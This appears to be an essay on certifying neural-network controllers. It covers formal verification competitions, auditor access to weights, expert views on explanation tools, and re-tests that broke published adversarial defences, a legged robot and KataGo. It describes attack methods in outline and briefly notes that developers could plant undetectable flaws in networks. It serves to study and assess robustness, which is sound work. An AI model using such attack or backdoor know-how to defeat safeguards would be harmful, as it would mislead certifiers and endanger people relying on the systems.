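An omission in the equations can be more serious. The toy loop in the first section subtracted 0.8 times the measured error at each step. If an engineer leaves out the measurement delay, the equation becomes e(t+1) = 0.2 · e(t). With V = e², V falls by 96% at every step, and the proof is valid for that equation. But if the real measurements are two steps old, the swings grow until the machine fails. The proof would correctly fail if the equations included the delay, but an engineer has to think of including it.

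### What verifiers can now attempt

Proofs about a single pass have progressed further. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered this year's competition. The ACAS Xu networks are still among the test problems, together with much larger networks for recognising images. The time limits for all the questions in a test set can total at most six hours, whereas Reluplex needed 110 hours for its first rule. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

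A typical question about an image network is whether small changes to one picture can alter its label. This is a question of local robustness, and EASA's view that formal methods seem limited to local evaluations still fits such networks well. Nobody can write "a pedestrian with an umbrella" as inequalities, the way an engineer can write "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away".

The competition has also had trouble with rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs fell slightly outside a rule's limits. One tool could then prove that a rule held while another found a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. Inputs must now obey the limits exactly. But computers still round the network's calculations, while many proofs assume exact arithmetic. A network proven to satisfy a rule by a tiny margin might therefore break it on the aircraft's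 computer. This is another reason for EASA's demand that applicants repeat their checks after converting a model.

### Does it help to look inside?

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* summarises the position of Winter and colleagues, who described TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme. They hold that machine-learning systems are complex white boxes whose operations experts can analyse in detail, rather than the black boxes they are commonly thought to be. This is true of ACAS Xu, since anyone with the weights can calculate what all 300 units do for a given input. But that doesn't tell them what the networks will do over a whole encounter, and TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme still depends on the statistical tests that Nessler and colleagues call for.

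Many auditors don't get the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outputs alone can't support a rigorous audit. Their case is strong, because Reluplex can't run without the weights, and a tester who has them can calculate which small change to an input does the most damage instead of guessing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to query the model, because its answers are evidence about the actual system. This is compatible with the other paper's claim that query access is not enough.

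ACAS Xu complicates the argument for white-box access. Bak and Tran's program runs the networks very many times without using their weights, so it would work with any other kind of model. It also needs a description of how the aircraft move. A certification body that insists on getting the weights but accepts a limit on queries, or does without a model of the machine, may have asked for the wrong thing.

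Full access has limits too. Theorists have shown that a developer could plant certain flaws in a network that no practical inspection would find.

Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe raise a more basic objection, mentioned in the first section, that nobody can yet certify machine learning like conventional software. Aviation certification guarantees that software works under all foreseeable conditions, and they think probabilities can't provide that guarantee. The few verification methods that could, those that always give the same verdict and never miss a violation, become unworkable as networks grow. As an example for image networks, they cite a certified accuracy of 35.42%, meaning that verification could prove the label was right and would survive small changes for only about a third of the test images. They suggest that the standards may have to change.

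Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe's objection is convincing for large image networks but less so for small controllers. In principle, Reluplex is the kind of method they ask for, although according to the Reluplex paper, rounding errors prevent a full guarantee. They also seem to expect more of conventional software than it delivers. At Sizewell B, analysts couldn't check some of the most complex code, and the experts settled on a failure probability for it.

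### What certification experts think of explanation tools

Explanation tools are meant to reveal more than a network's outputs do, without requiring anyone to read its weights. One popular tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. For ACAS Xu, it might show that the intruder's direction led to a sudden change of advice.

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts in certification and explanation tools. The experts had used the tools successfully to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand their data. They saw little potential for using the tools to assure that a system is safe. Some expected the tools to play only a minor part in certification, and others would include them as one small piece of evidence among many.

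The experts had practical reasons for their doubts. Different tools can explain the same decision differently, and some give a new answer when rerun. Researchers have also done little work on explanations for time series, the kind of data a controller reads. The interviewers found the experts through their own contacts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the sample is narrow. But the experts worked on such tools or on certification, so one might have expected them to be more enthusiastic.

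Two of them raised a problem for certification bodies. They said certifiers currently check whether the manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation tool can produce false evidence without anyone meaning to deceive. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanations are right, which is hardly possible today, or the certifier has to investigate how the tool produced them, which takes expertise that many certifiers may not have.

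Another expert pointed out that testers of conventional software assume that competent programmers don't make errors that look random, and that the result of testing one case also applies to similar cases. If one intruder were one degree to the left of directly behind the drone and another were one degree to the right, most testers would consider the cases similar and test only one. But the ACAS Xu networks receive these two directions as numbers near opposite ends of the input range.

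## Robustness claims that passed expert review and later failed

Proofs like those for ACAS Xu are infeasible for many larger networks, but researchers can still attack these networks by searching for the inputs or disturbances most likely to make them fail. Several teams have attacked networks that other experts had accepted as robust, and the results are a rough test of those experts' judgement.

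### Toppling a competition-winning robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first, trained for caves and snowy mountains, seldom failed in the field and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, in which robots cross difficult underground terrain. The second was much simpler and walked without sensing the ground ahead.

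To attack the competition controller, the team trained a second network to make the robot fall in simulation. This attacker could give false speed and turning commands, shift the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to three degrees, and push its feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of a large bottle of water. It could only change these disturbances gradually. The limits were realistic, since the real robot's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost three degrees on a flat indoor floor.

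No single kind of disturbance toppled the robot, but any two together did. The team then repeated the attack on the real robot on flat ground, using false commands and orientation errors. The robot lost its balance when the orientation errors were allowed to reach three degrees, but not when they were limited to two.

Standard tests missed a weakness in the simpler controller. The team tried four common tests, such as a constant push in a random direction, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. By the zero-failure rule, this supports a failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for pushes chosen the way the tests chose them. A trained attacker that pushed no harder made the robot fall every time.

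Shi and colleagues also measured how well people find such weaknesses. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple a simulated robot running the simpler controller, using a joystick to push it and give it false commands. Only three succeeded. If every volunteer had the same 3% chance, it would take 23 of them for an even chance that at least one would find the weakness. The trained attacker took 1.4 seconds on average, not counting its earlier training in simulation. The volunteers saw only the robot's movements, so experts who could read the training settings might have done better.

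Shi and colleagues trained the competition controller further, with the attacker replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to five degrees. The real robot also stayed on its feet while an operator pushed it, and in simulation the controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before. But they do not guarantee that they found every weakness, and they never interfered with the 208 height readings that the controller uses to sense the ground.

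In another experiment, they deliberately trained the simpler controller with pushes only from roughly the front and back. The first attacker toppled it from one side. After retraining fixed that weakness, the next attacker toppled it from the other side. An expert reading the training settings could have spotted the missing sideways pushes without running any attack.

The weakness isn't peculiar to learned controllers. The team also toppled a conventional controller for another robot in simulation.

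### Nine defences at one conference

Image classifiers provide a larger sample of expert verdicts. An attacker can often make a network mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Conferences have published many proposed defences after review by independent experts. The papers usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after an attacker changes each one within a stated limit.

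In 2018 the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers that used experiments instead of proofs to support claims that their methods could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested all nine methods and defeated six completely and one partially.

The seven defences had the same fault. Most attacks change an image in small steps, following a gradient towards a wrong answer. These defences hid or scrambled the gradient, so the attacks in their own papers failed, but a better attack could still find the wrong answers.

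Reviewers could have noticed some of the problems from the papers. "Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, but only 67% against attack images prepared on a different network. An attacker who knows more should do at least as much damage, so the 80% was too high. The re-test measured 30%. Another team had tested its randomised network only with single-step attacks, and its accuracy fell to zero under a longer attack. A third team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

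The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. One paper already included the checks that would have exposed a hidden slope, and its defence kept 47% accuracy in the re-test. The other paper claimed only about 16% accuracy, even though the attacker could change each pixel only about half as much. That paper had tested its defence with a strong attack, which probably explains the modest claim.

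The reviewers, whose record looks poor, were judging whether a paper was worth publishing rather than certifying a product. The re-test also took a lot of work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper to help authors and reviewers avoid such mistakes. It contains a checklist grouped into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases. Authors should state what the attacker knows and may change, design attacks for the particular defence, and publish their code and trained model. Other items are simple consistency checks. For example, if doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the original attack stopped too early.

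Each item is on the list because its authors knew of several faulty evaluations that the item would have exposed. The list therefore works much like the prompts in UL 4600, but its authors call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and think that some useless defences would probably satisfy all of them. Some of the strongest defences known at the time did not satisfy them all. In the first item, the authors tell readers not to follow the list mindlessly.

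*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) has an appendix, evidently added after the checklist came out, that answers each item in a line or two. The answer to the item on accuracy on ordinary images is "We reported." The answer to the item on what the attacker knows and may do is mostly a list of features that the defence does not have. Some answers point to results elsewhere in the paper, and the defence may be good, but a reviewer who checked only that every item had an answer would learn very little.

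*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with five warning signs from the ICLR re-test. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence didn't rely on a hidden slope. The signs miss some cases, as Athalye and colleagues had warned they might, so passing the test is not conclusive.

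### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 authors were testing nearly all new defences against attacks designed specifically for them, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences that leading conferences had accepted and weakened every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed that the re-tests were accurate.

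The table gives six examples. The last column matches each failure with an item on the 2019 checklist, where one fits.

| Defence | Published result | Re-test | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% accuracy | 0% | More steps should not help the attack |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Accuracy plotted against the size of the change |
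| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | Under 5% | Very large changes should reduce accuracy to guessing |
| Mixup inference | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% | Attacks designed for the defence should beat all others |
| The odds are odd | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected | No obvious one |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% accuracy | 37% | No obvious one |

The first failure was the easiest to prevent. The paper's main attacks stopped after ten steps. Taking larger steps reduced accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 of them reduced it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it further. An auditor could have exposed the problem by asking a fixed question about the number of steps, without understanding the defence.

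In the paper on error-correcting codes, the authors made the right plot but misread it. It showed nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey. No classifier can tell what a plain grey image originally showed, so the attack must have been faulty, but the authors took the plot as crucial evidence that their defence was genuine. An auditor who asked for the plot would have received it, but someone would still have had to notice the problem.

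Spotting some of these failures took knowledge that no general checklist contains. One paper reported that its defence for handwritten digits kept over 75% accuracy after an attacker had altered 55 pixels. Earlier research had shown that altering 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit, so the claim was implausible. In the re-test, the attacker typically needed to alter about 15 pixels, the same as with no defence. For another defence, the team read the code and found that the attack its authors had used to test it left out a standard step, which is a good argument for giving reviewers the code.

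Inspection could also mislead the re-testers. The paper presenting the last defence in the table seemed to do everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues at first believed the defence would withstand their attacks. They then noticed that the attack used in the paper was partly directed at an unnecessary goal, and a corrected attack was more effective. The defence kept some of its robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

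All thirteen defences failed, but that doesn't give a failure rate for published defences in general, because the team chose papers that illustrated different ideas. The team did report every defence it had selected, so it did not leave out any that held up.

### What has changed since

Researchers have automated part of the checklist with AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four different attacks and automatically checks whether each has run long enough. That check would have caught the ensemble that its authors attacked for only ten steps. AutoAttack also makes results easier to compare, since authors no longer choose the settings. The 2026 paper still cites the 2019 checklist and repeats its criticism that researchers often measure robustness badly.

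Tramèr and colleagues had doubts about relying on a standard attack tool such as AutoAttack. It had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partially broke two of those, which they broke completely. It couldn't run directly on many of the others, such as those that reject suspicious inputs. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. A standard attack therefore gives certifiers a useful minimum test, but developers may design for it, as they may for any fixed test.

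### A Go program that loses to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Although it isn't control software, its network is a learned policy, and each move it makes affects the position it faces next.

Researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. The opponent is otherwise a weak player. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo evaluates as safe. Human experts have copied the trick, and novices can easily learn to defend against it. Nobody would have predicted this weakness from KataGo's results against strong players.

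*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the weakness could be fixed. KataGo's developer had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022, and the program soon defended well against the original opponent. The researchers then trained new opponents. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games with another kind of ring. A second used a trick that involved no ring and won 91% of games, with KataGo searching less deeply. The developer added positions from both to the training. A further opponent still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps before each move, 16 times as many as in the 2022 result.

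Another defence put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search depth. Replacing KataGo's network with a different type didn't remove the weakness either.

The defences stopped the original trick from working, and some of the new opponents won much less often when KataGo searched more deeply. But the program seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common.

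This makes the success of the retrained robot look less certain. The robot faced fewer rounds of attack, and its attackers had strict limits on what they could change, so its robustness may well be real. But KataGo also seemed robust at several points. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did fairly badly against the version it had trained to beat, yet the final attacker beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these versions had been no more robust than the last version, and that their attackers had got stuck during training.

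### Why a failed attack proves less

An attacker can refute a claim of robustness with one method that works, but the defender can confirm it only by showing that no method does, which Athalye and colleagues call an asymmetry. A successful attack counts only if it stays within the limits of the claim. For example, knocking over a 50-kilogram robot with 10,000 newtons would not refute a claim about much smaller forces.

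A short calculation shows how much a failed attack is worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a controller is robust. Let d be the probability that an attack exposes a controller that isn't. If the attack fails, the chance that the controller is robust becomes, by Bayes' rule,

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 · (1 − d)) = 1 / (2 − d).

One of the robotics volunteers had a 3% chance of exposing a weak controller (d = 0.03), so a failed attempt by that volunteer would raise the probability that a controller is robust only from 50% to 50.8%. If an attack that exposes 95% of weak controllers failed, the probability would rise from 50% to 95%. A failed attack can therefore be good evidence of robustness, but only if we know that the attack usually exposes weak controllers.

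Nobody knows d for a new type of controller. One item on the 2019 checklist partly addresses this by calling for a new attack to be tried on models that researchers have broken before or have built with deliberate flaws. If the attack misses half of them, its failure on the real controller is little evidence that the controller is robust. Even a perfect result would show only that the attack finds flaws somebody has already thought of.

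Several failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than one if the attacks work in different ways. Ten similar programs may all get stuck at the same point, just as two assessors may both overlook wet roads. Tramèr and colleagues called their verdict on the last defence in their table empirical, but they gave reasons for thinking they had measured its robustness fairly accurately: the defence was simple, their attack was simple, and more steps and repeated attempts hardly changed the result.

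### Do attacks resemble ordinary operation?

Attacks are a relevant test even for a factory or aircraft controller that faces wind and worn sensors but no attacker, because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, they also estimate the worst that could happen by chance. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas an attacker looks for it directly. Random simulation of ACAS Xu missed collisions for the same reason, and the backward search found them.

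The answer convincingly defends attacks as a way to find faults, but an attack doesn't show how often a fault would matter. Suppose a robot falls only after a specific sequence of seven pushes, each from one of four directions. Seven random pushes would match that sequence about once in 16,000 attempts. A certifier may accept the risk if such pushes are rare and a fall only scratches the paint, but not if the robot carries acid.

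Carlini and colleagues also concede that the usual limit on attacks in image research, which allows only small changes to the pixels, doesn't match real threats very well. They expect a network that fails under this limit to fail under realistic conditions too, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will hold up under those conditions. Shi and colleagues based their limits on experience with robots in the field.

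Ordinary disturbances are also not always as random as the objection assumes. ANYmal's orientation errors tend to grow when the robot is on slippery ground or is pushed. A stumble can therefore make the next reading less accurate just when the controller most needs an accurate one. Random errors that are independent of the robot's movements would not reproduce this effect.
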